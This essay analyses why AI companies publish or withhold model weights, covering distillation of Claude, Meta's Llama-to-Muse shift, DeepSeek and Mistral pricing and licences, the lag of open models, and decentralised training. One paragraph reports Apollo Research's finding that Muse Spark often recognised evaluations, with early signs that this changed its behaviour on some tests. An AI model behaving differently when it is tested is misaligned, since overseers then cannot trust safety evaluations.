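Some critics think AI companies warn of danger mainly to serve their commercial interests. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would put the industry under their control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Amodei rejected the charge. Neither critic was neutral, though that does not make them wrong. LeCun's employer was giving away its own models at the time, and Sacks was fighting state AI laws.

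A better test is to look at cases where safety and income conflict. Anthropic gives up sales by restricting Mythos, at least in the short run, and that counts in its favour. OpenAI judged gpt-oss, which is about as capable as o4-mini, safe enough to publish, so danger cannot be the main reason it kept o4-mini closed. This weakens its safety argument, at least for its smaller models. OpenAI had also not published GPT-3 by then, although anyone could download far stronger models. It may have had other reasons to withhold old weights, such as the risk that they would reveal copyrighted training text, but these also concern the company's interests more than the public's.

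OpenAI and Anthropic have both commercial and safety reasons to keep the weights of their strongest models, so we can't infer much from that choice about which reason determines it. I think safety is a real reason for keeping those weights, but mostly an afterthought for their other models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about AI catastrophe, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic played down to investors both the danger of its technology and how much it would sacrifice for safety. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

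Anthropic's legal structure gives it some room to put safety first. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore cannot force it to publish or withhold anything. But how well this protects the public depends on the founders' judgement. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a competent governance body rather than a safety body.

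### Falling prices, close rivals and distillation

A closed model earns its margin only while customers cannot get something similar elsewhere for less. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that no training run is certain to succeed.

Both companies are already cutting prices. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have grown by about $6 billion without price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. In October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range.

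A lab can cut its prices without cutting its margins if its costs also fall. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that it kept its margins because the model is also cheaper to run. Margins are at risk when a rival forces prices down faster than costs fall.

Customers also switch providers quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 144% to 47% over the summer, which Mowshowitz blames on a period when its models were weaker in practice than their competitors. OpenAI grew by nearly half in the same quarter. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

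Distillation can shorten that lag. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and computers to train it on, but can skip much of the research into which examples and rewards produce good behaviour.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, and in January 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also called distillation a legitimate method that frontier companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to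 competitors using the method in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

The accused companies operated at very different scales. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges could still help with a narrow task, such as teaching a style of reasoning, but they seem too few to explain a whole model.

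If the average answer ran to 5,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost about $800,000. Both numbers are my assumptions, but even ten times that amount would be tiny next to the cost of the research behind Claude.

By September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, DeepSeek had denied the earlier charge that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web text used for its base model contained many AI-written answers. Others replied that the American companies had treated everyone else's work similarly. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused it of stealing training data on a massive scale. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about where standard industry practice begins.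 The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but doesn't reduce the commercial threat.

Anthropic may earn substantial revenue from distillers, which it would lose by shutting them out. OnlyCFO reports a disclosure that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from companies that broke its usage policies, and takes this to be mainly distillation. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, 6% would be about $2 billion. The exchanges in Anthropic's February statement could have cost only a small fraction of that, so either distillation has grown enormously or, more likely, the 5–7% includes a lot of other forbidden use.

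Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive by closing suspicious accounts, blocking regions and hiding a model's intermediate steps. They can't stop a determined buyer, because any answer useful enough to sell can also be used to train another model. Long's proposed protocol models would have the same weakness, because the network would still sell its answers, and detecting and banning thousands of fraudulent accounts might be harder without a central operator.

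## Meta: from open Llama models to a closed flagship

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the weights of its best language models from 2023 until 2025. In April 2026 it launched a new flagship that ran only on its own servers, and three months later it began charging developers for access. By October it was publishing weights again, including those of a very large model, but not those of its strongest models.

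### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $160.6 billion of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024. Publishing a model therefore put almost no income at risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an essay released with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024 that free weights undercut companies that sell access to models, but not Meta. He also thought competition was so close that giving away any one model would not give up much of a lead.

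He also expected to save money. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* reports that in April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how Meta had shared its data-centre hardware designs through the Open Compute Project. He said this had expanded supply chains, which lowered prices and saved billions of dollars. He hoped outside developers would similarly find cheaper ways to run Llama.

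Even a modest saving could have covered the cost of training Llama. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, took about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train, or some $62 million at $2 an hour. If Meta spent $1 billion a year running models for its own users, and outsiders' improvements cut that by 10%, the saving would cover the training run in about seven months. This saving is the G in the break-even formula, the benefit that a release brings to another part of the business. The $1 billion is an invented figure, and the $62 million leaves out research and salaries, but a company with billions of users could easily have gained more than it spent.

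Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company's technology. Meta reaches most people through phones, where Apple and Google set the rules, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* describes his frustration with Apple as a main motive for Llama. If developers everywhere built their tools around Llama, Meta would always have a good model that nobody could take away. He wrote that this required the models to be open "generation after generation".

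Zuckerberg argued publicly that if everyone had similar models, governments and companies with more computers could keep small-scale misuse in check. Time quotes Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, who replied that some large actors are themselves the danger and that authoritarian states would probably repurpose Llama. Zuckerberg's argument is also weaker for threats like biological weapons, where an attacker only has to succeed once.

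Zuckerberg had attached conditions to his promise before he wrote the essay. When Patel asked him about giving away a model that cost $10 billion, he said he would be willing if Meta judged that it passed safety tests and benefited everyone involved.

### What the Llama licence allowed

Meta called Llama open source, but its licence had too many restrictions for that. Meta offered the first version, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week, and Meta could not get them back. From Llama 2, in July 2023, people could download the weights and build products with them, within several limits:

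- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse.
- Users could not train other language models on Llama's answers. Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1, on condition that the name of any such model began with "Llama".
- Users had to follow a policy that ruled out military and various other uses. Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024.
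- Individuals and companies based in the European Union received no rights to the Llama 4 models, though they could use other people's products that contained them.

The restrictions made commercial sense. The user limit affected only a handful of Meta's largest rivals and left Meta free to negotiate with them. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta a share of their revenue, and a 2025 court filing showed that some hosts did. Llama therefore brought in a little direct income, although Meta hasn't disclosed how much.

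### From Llama 4 to Muse

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025, and developers were disappointed. Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers, and it came close to the top. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that tuning a model for the Arena was "relatively easy" and that Meta would rely mainly on its own products to judge quality. Some people also accused Meta of training on the test questions, which an executive denied. Meta had announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

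Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's AI work around a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. To lead it, he hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal worth $14.3 billion, and he offered some engineers pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*, which cites Reuters. The Scale deal alone cost about 230 times the estimated cost of training the largest Llama 3.1 model.

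The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes access through the company's app and website and a private API preview for selected users, but gives no reason for withholding the weights. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models.

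| Date | Model | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion weights | Weights, under the Llama licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Weights, under the Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's app and website; private API preview |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Paid API |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Weights, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence |
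| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Paid API |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Subscription only |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

According to Quartz (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model that Meta charged businesses to use. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, about a quarter of what Zuckerberg said OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. It kept these prices for the later, stronger Muse Spark 1.3.

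Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, shows how a company can publish a small model and keep its best one closed. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for work on a person's own machine, such as coding or analysing private documents. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its Apache licence as a "step up" from Llama's. Glimmer has about a twenty-seventh as many weights as Muse Spark 1.2, so it takes few customers from the paid models. It also gives developers a reason to learn Meta's tools. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss.

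Meta went further in October by publishing Muse Spark 1.2 itself, but it was already selling better models. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 points on its index of general ability, two fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Meta offers Wonder Full only to people who pay at least $50 a month for its coding assistant, and there is no public API. This makes Meta's best model less accessible than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to any developer.

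### Why Meta changed course

Meta has never fully explained the change, so the reasons have to come from what it did and when.

Cost is the most obvious explanation. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports that Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Published a 6,500-Word Essay on AI* reports that investors were growing impatient after a collapse in Meta's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment). This is good evidence that Meta needs its AI work to make money, but weaker evidence about the cost of Muse Spark, because Meta claims that its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Meta may have used that gain to make a stronger model, though. It also published Muse Spark 1.2 in the same year as its record spending, so high costs can't rule out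 free releases altogether.

Rivals had also built on Llama. DeepSeek built some of the smaller reasoning models it published with R1 in January 2025 from two Llama models, and Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version. This seems a weak reason for the change, because by 2026 Chinese developers had strong models of their own and no longer needed Meta's. Fortune (2026) also reports that Zuckerberg gave competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as a reason for open release when he argued for it again that August.

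Zuckerberg had already written in a July 2025 letter that very advanced AI would bring new risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Muse Spark's safeguards included filtered training data, safety training and controls on the system around the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out those controls and train away many of the model's refusals. A model that is safe enough to host may therefore not be safe enough to publish, which could explain why Meta waited. Meta gave Muse Spark 1.2 more safety training before publishing it, and says the model met the thresholds its rules require.

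Safety tests are only useful if the model behaves the same way outside them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta found early signs that this changed the model's behaviour on a few tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities. This would matter more if Meta had published the weights, because it couldn't take them back if the tests were wrong. But Meta didn't consider the finding an obstacle to launching Muse Spark, and it has never said that it kept the weights private for safety reasons.

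The best-supported explanation is that Meta wanted to charge for its models. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, write that the new laboratory prioritised models that Meta could keep and sell. The market for models had also grown. In 2024, the year of Zuckerberg's essay, Anthropic's revenue was less than a day of Meta's advertising sales. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic's revenue was about 42 times its 2024 total. By giving away a frontier model, Meta would therefore forgo much more potential revenue than before.

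Meta's low prices complicate this explanation. If customers send three input tokens for every output token, Muse Spark 1.1 brings in an average of $2 per million tokens, so Meta would have to sell 800 trillion tokens to earn 1% of its 2024 advertising revenue. Meta also offers a "contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3, which LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists at 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens. Those prices make more sense if Meta mainly wants developers, and perhaps their usage data, at this stage. *Meta Sparks A Price War* argues that advertising income lets Meta undercut companies that depend on API sales. But Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Opus 5.5, so Meta seems willing to charge full price once it has a model that can command it.

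Llama 4's failure probably also contributed to Meta's move to a closed model. Releasing weights helps a company set the standard only if people want to use them, and many developers had moved to Chinese models. Meta could also use the cheaper ways of running models that people developed for DeepSeek's weights without releasing any weights of its own. It therefore had less to gain from giving away its next model, just as selling it had become more attractive.

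### Long's prediction

In 2024 Long predicted that companies could not go on releasing costly models for free. Until August 2026 Meta looked like the best example of this. It had published no successor to Llama 4 for sixteen months and had started selling access to its models instead, even though its advertising income made it better placed than almost any other company to keep giving them away.

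Muse Spark Open is evidence against the prediction. With 816 billion weights, it is larger than DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside platforms that offered it through their APIs on the first day. People can run it at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each if they store each weight in one byte. Other companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, still publish large models.

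Meta fits a narrower version of the prediction much better, namely that companies will stop giving away their best models while they can still sell them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent versions of its models. If the same is true of Meta, it loses little revenue by publishing a model it has already replaced. It also keeps some control through the Muse Model License, which lets "many developers" use the model for free and has commercial terms for others.

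Meta has returned to open weights with only two releases and a promise, so it could stop again. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* doubts Meta's willingness to follow through on its broader commitments, and Zuckerberg had promised only "some" open models. He was also asking Washington to support American open models at the time, so the releases may depend partly on how useful they are politically.

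Even older open models are a problem for Long's third way. If a network of computer owners trained a model together, its customers could instead use Muse Spark Open from hosts with no training costs to recover. The network's model would need to be clearly better than the ones Meta has finished selling, and it would have only a few months to make money before Meta published its next open model.

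## DeepSeek and Mistral: publishing the weights and selling the service

Meta can give models away because it makes its money from advertising. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral AI do little besides build AI models, yet both publish the weights of large ones and charge for using them. They can do this because most customers don't want to run such a model themselves. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, all of Mistral's examples for running its largest model use eight GPUs. At an assumed $3 an hour each, that is about $210,000 a year, however little the machine is used. A company that needs the model for a few hours a day saves money by paying per request, and the developer is an obvious seller.

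Businesses also pay developers to adapt a model to their own data or install it on their premises. A popular free model makes its developer better known and helps it hire. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a company loses nothing by publishing its work, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on it. Some developers publish models to help sell something else. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and rents cloud computing to businesses that use them, and Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, which people mostly run on Nvidia chips. Others have a backer whose money comes from elsewhere. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded, paid for DeepSeek's early work, and the French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, holds shares in Mistral.

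### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its costs

In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to American export rules. DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the final run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. In its *Nature* paper on R1, it put the cost of turning V3 into a reasoning model at $294,000, calculated the same way and excluding the cost of V3 itself.

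DeepSeek did not rent its chips, however. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the V3 figure. The same machines also served users and ran other experiments, so only part of that cost should be attributed to V3. But a rival with only $5.6 million could not have repeated the work unless it already knew which methods would succeed. V4 probably cost more to train than V3. According to details SemiAnalysis compiled from DeepSeek's documents, V4-Pro was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of text, over twice as many as V3.

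DeepSeek has also published the costs of one day of serving, from the end of February 2025:

1. V3 and R1 took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. About 342 billion of the input tokens were "cached", which means that the servers had already processed the same text in an earlier request and could reuse the result.
2. The work occupied about 1,814 H800 chips on average. At $2 an hour, that cost $87,072.
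3. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027.

The theoretical profit was 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue. DeepSeek acknowledged that its real revenue, which it didn't disclose, was much lower because its app and website were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and customers got discounts at night. At V3's prices, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, so DeepSeek would have covered the cost of the chips if customers had paid for 31% of the tokens. It is therefore plausible, though not certain, that serving paid for itself.

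DeepSeek's theoretical revenue also comes to about $205 million a year, less than 5% of what Anthropic earned in 2025. DeepSeek could have paid for many training runs like V3's with that, but not for a billion-dollar one.

### Free weights and changing prices

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports the same licence for the next model, released in September. A cloud company can therefore sell either model in competition with DeepSeek without paying it.

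DeepSeek has changed the price of its own service repeatedly. A price history on Substack, karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, dates a permanent 75% cut for V4-Pro to 22 May. In August DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version and raised the price. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), a million output tokens now cost 27 yuan instead of 6 during Beijing's working hours, and a million cached input tokens cost 0.3 yuan instead of 0.025, a rise of 1,100%. At other times customers pay half. DeepSeek probably charges double during working hours because it is short of chips then, which would help to explain the rise.

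The higher prices lasted four weeks. In its September announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) reports that the model outperforms V4-Pro on several tests and is much cheaper to run. It has 552 billion weights but uses only 8 billion to process input and 16 billion to generate output. It also needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much disk space to store text it has already processed. From 14 September, DeepSeek sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash at the lower rates, and said it would do so until it launched V4.1-Pro.

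### When other companies sell the same model

Nvidia added the August version of V4-Pro to its trial service on 24 August (NVIDIA, 2026), eleven days after DeepSeek published the weights. Doubleword, an independent host that mainly sells processing in large batches, offers it too. The table compares DeepSeek's prices with those in Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical job for a coding agent, a program that works through a long task by calling the model repeatedly. The job uses 1 million new input tokens, 10 million cached input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

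| Seller and terms | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro preview, June | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.65 |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, August, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $2.55 |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro, August, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $1.28 |
| Doubleword, V4-Pro, immediate | $1.32 | $0.13 | $3.96 | $3.41 |
| Doubleword, V4-Pro, delayed | $0.99 | $0.10 | $2.97 | $2.58 |
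| Doubleword, V4-Pro, within 24 hours | $0.66 | $0.07 | $1.98 | $1.76 |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.30 |

The June prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The August prices for output and new input are converted from yuan at the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's dollar price for cached input.

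Doubleword has no training bill to recover, so by the break-even argument it should undercut DeepSeek. But it charges what DeepSeek charged at peak hours for new input and output, and about three times as much for cached input, which makes the example job a third more expensive. One host is weak evidence about a whole market, and Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* notes that outside hosts have undercut DeepSeek. Still, DeepSeek seems to have an advantage in reusing cached text, which agents do constantly. It designs its models and its serving software together, while a host has to adapt to each new design after release.

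DeepSeek's best protection against other hosts is its next model. A host that set up V4-Pro in August was competing by mid-September with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did the example job for less than a quarter of V4-Pro's peak price. The host could switch to V4.1-Flash, whose weights are also free, but it would first have to adapt its systems to the new architecture.

A company that has tested its software on V4-Pro can keep using the model through Doubleword, one of the hosts, even though DeepSeek has stopped selling it. A closed API can't offer customers this option. DeepSeek earns nothing from customers who use V4-Pro through Doubleword.

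### Mistral's restriction on hosts

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, has tried several ways of limiting that loss. Its July 2024 licence for Mistral Large 2 allowed only research and non-commercial use of the weights (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*), but businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid API. In December 2025 Mistral released Large 3 under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025), which lets any cloud company sell it.

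Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on 29 October. The model's licence, a modified version of the MIT licence, lets anyone run it, train it further and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

The restriction applies only to companies that would compete with Mistral. A bank can still run Large 4 on its own servers for free, while a cloud company that wants to host it has to negotiate with Mistral. Mistral can't see what happens on private machines, but hosts have to advertise, so breaches should be easy to spot. Mistral gives up some of the reach that free hosting brings, and the model, like Llama, doesn't meet the OSI's definition of open source.

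The licence does not protect Mistral from competition from other open models. Large 4 has about a trillion weights, of which some 52 billion are active at a time. Mistral claims it has the highest score among Western open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, but acknowledges that Chinese models score higher. Since anyone can host V4.1-Flash without paying a licence fee, Mistral can't charge much for capability alone.

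Mistral can charge for being European. In August it announced that it would run models on computers within a customer's region and build new European computing capacity. The French shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to pay it €100 million over five years. Mistral also offers a specialised variant of Large 4 to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. In September it raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. That valuation reflects investors' expectations more than current revenue, and Mistral will need much more revenue from customers to justify it.

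### How far open models trail

How much an open-weight developer can charge depends partly on how close its model comes to the best closed one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed by four months on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the time between the two dates.

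The test for "significantly better" is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must instead score higher on the index itself, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the previous November. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

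The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those more than eight months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as the low end.

Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs hold back some of their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may exaggerate the difference, though, because researchers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run a model less well than its developer does.

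The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied only hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It measured this in two ways:

- On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.
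- In a simulated company network, models had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not at the frontier.

AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Early evidence suggests they haven't yet. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than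 the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI's method differs from AISI's, so the higher figure does not prove that the gap has widened again.

Open models are far cheaper to use. AISI calculated that one full run of the network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Those prices predate DeepSeek's August increase, but even if every token had become twelve times as expensive, the V4-Pro run would have cost about $14. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

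Tom's Hardware is more cautious about V4.1-Flash. In October's updated version it scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and it ranked among the worst models at declining to answer when it did not know. Closed developers can still charge for reliability as well as for being first. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so an open model that arrives four to seven months late competes mainly with products their makers are about to replace.

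### Public funding: Apertus

Public money can pay for a model that doesn't need to earn revenue. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights under the Apache licence, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, which brought Apertus much closer to the OSI's definition than DeepSeek's or Mistral's models. The training text covered more than a thousand languages, and the developers removed material from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. They used Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and estimated that training the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 of them. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million.

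Apertus is far from the frontier. On its developers' general language tests, the larger model scored about the same as a Llama 3.1 model of the same size that was more than a year older. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by a standard approximation of six FLOP per weight per training token. Epoch AI roughly estimates ten times as much for GPT-5 and about 80 times as much for Grok 4. The run would have occupied more than a third of the Alps supercomputer for three months, and scientists in many other fields also need that machine. A small country can pay for a model that serves its languages and respects its laws on data, but to stay near the frontier it would have to spend far more, and do so every few months.

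### Whether companies will keep publishing weights

Alibaba's record supports Long's prediction that free releases will end. In July 2025 it released a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, which Epoch AI lists as open without restrictions. Two months later it launched Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion weights and took an estimated three times as much computation to train, and sold it only through an API. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, was also available only through an API. Alibaba kept both models closed even though its cloud business gains from free ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has always kept its main Doubao models closed.

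Other developers delay the weights or restrict them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, while Mistral's customers waited 23 days for the weights of Large 4. Such a delay brings in little income when a model stays in use for months, but it lets the developer sign up customers before other hosts can serve the model.

Governments could also end the practice. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, questioned whether China's government would keep allowing its companies to give away strategically valuable models. Chinese companies have kept doing so for more than a year since, but the government could change its policy at any time.

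Developers will probably keep releasing weights. Many American and European businesses would hesitate to send confidential data to a server in China, so Chinese developers can reach them more easily by offering weights that the businesses can run elsewhere. When a company stops releasing weights, it also leaves an opening for others. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, now publishes models too, and according to Tom's Hardware its MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the only model in its class that costs less per task than V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek has released strong models under the most permissive terms and kept improving them, although nobody outside the company knows whether its sales pay for the research.

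Mistral's licence seems the more likely model for companies that depend on outside investors, because it lets them keep publishing weights without subsidising their competitors. Meta took a similar approach when it set commercial terms for some users of Muse Spark Open. A licence that reserves hosting for the developer also weakens Long's prediction, because the developer can earn from the service much as it would from a closed model, while everyone else can still run their own copies.

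## Prime Intellect and Nous Research: training over the internet with approved participants

Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral publish their weights but train on machines that one organisation controls. Two American start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have pre-trained models on computers that belong to many owners and communicate over the internet. Both published the weights, and Long's three-way scheme leaves out this combination of decentralised training and published weights.

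Prime Intellect, founded in 2023, originally planned to let anyone contribute computing, capital or code to train models together and "share in their ownership and benefits", as it wrote in its founding plan. Fortune reported that the company had raised $5.5 million for a platform that would gather surplus computing power to build open models (Rowe, 2024).

Both companies chose who could take part in their pre-training runs. This is a simple way to guard against participants who send back false results, which could damage the shared model. But it limits the network to computer owners the organiser trusts.

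### Training alone, then averaging

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. All participants start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from θ. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, with one number for every weight in the model.
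4. The participants exchange their pseudo-gradients and take the average.
5. Each applies the average to θ, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds (momentum). Everyone now has the same new weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 when a round begins, and two participants finish with 0.46 and 0.52. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.04 and −0.02, which average 0.01. Without momentum, both restart from 0.49. Ordinary training would have given a different result, because after the first step the two participants were working from different weights.

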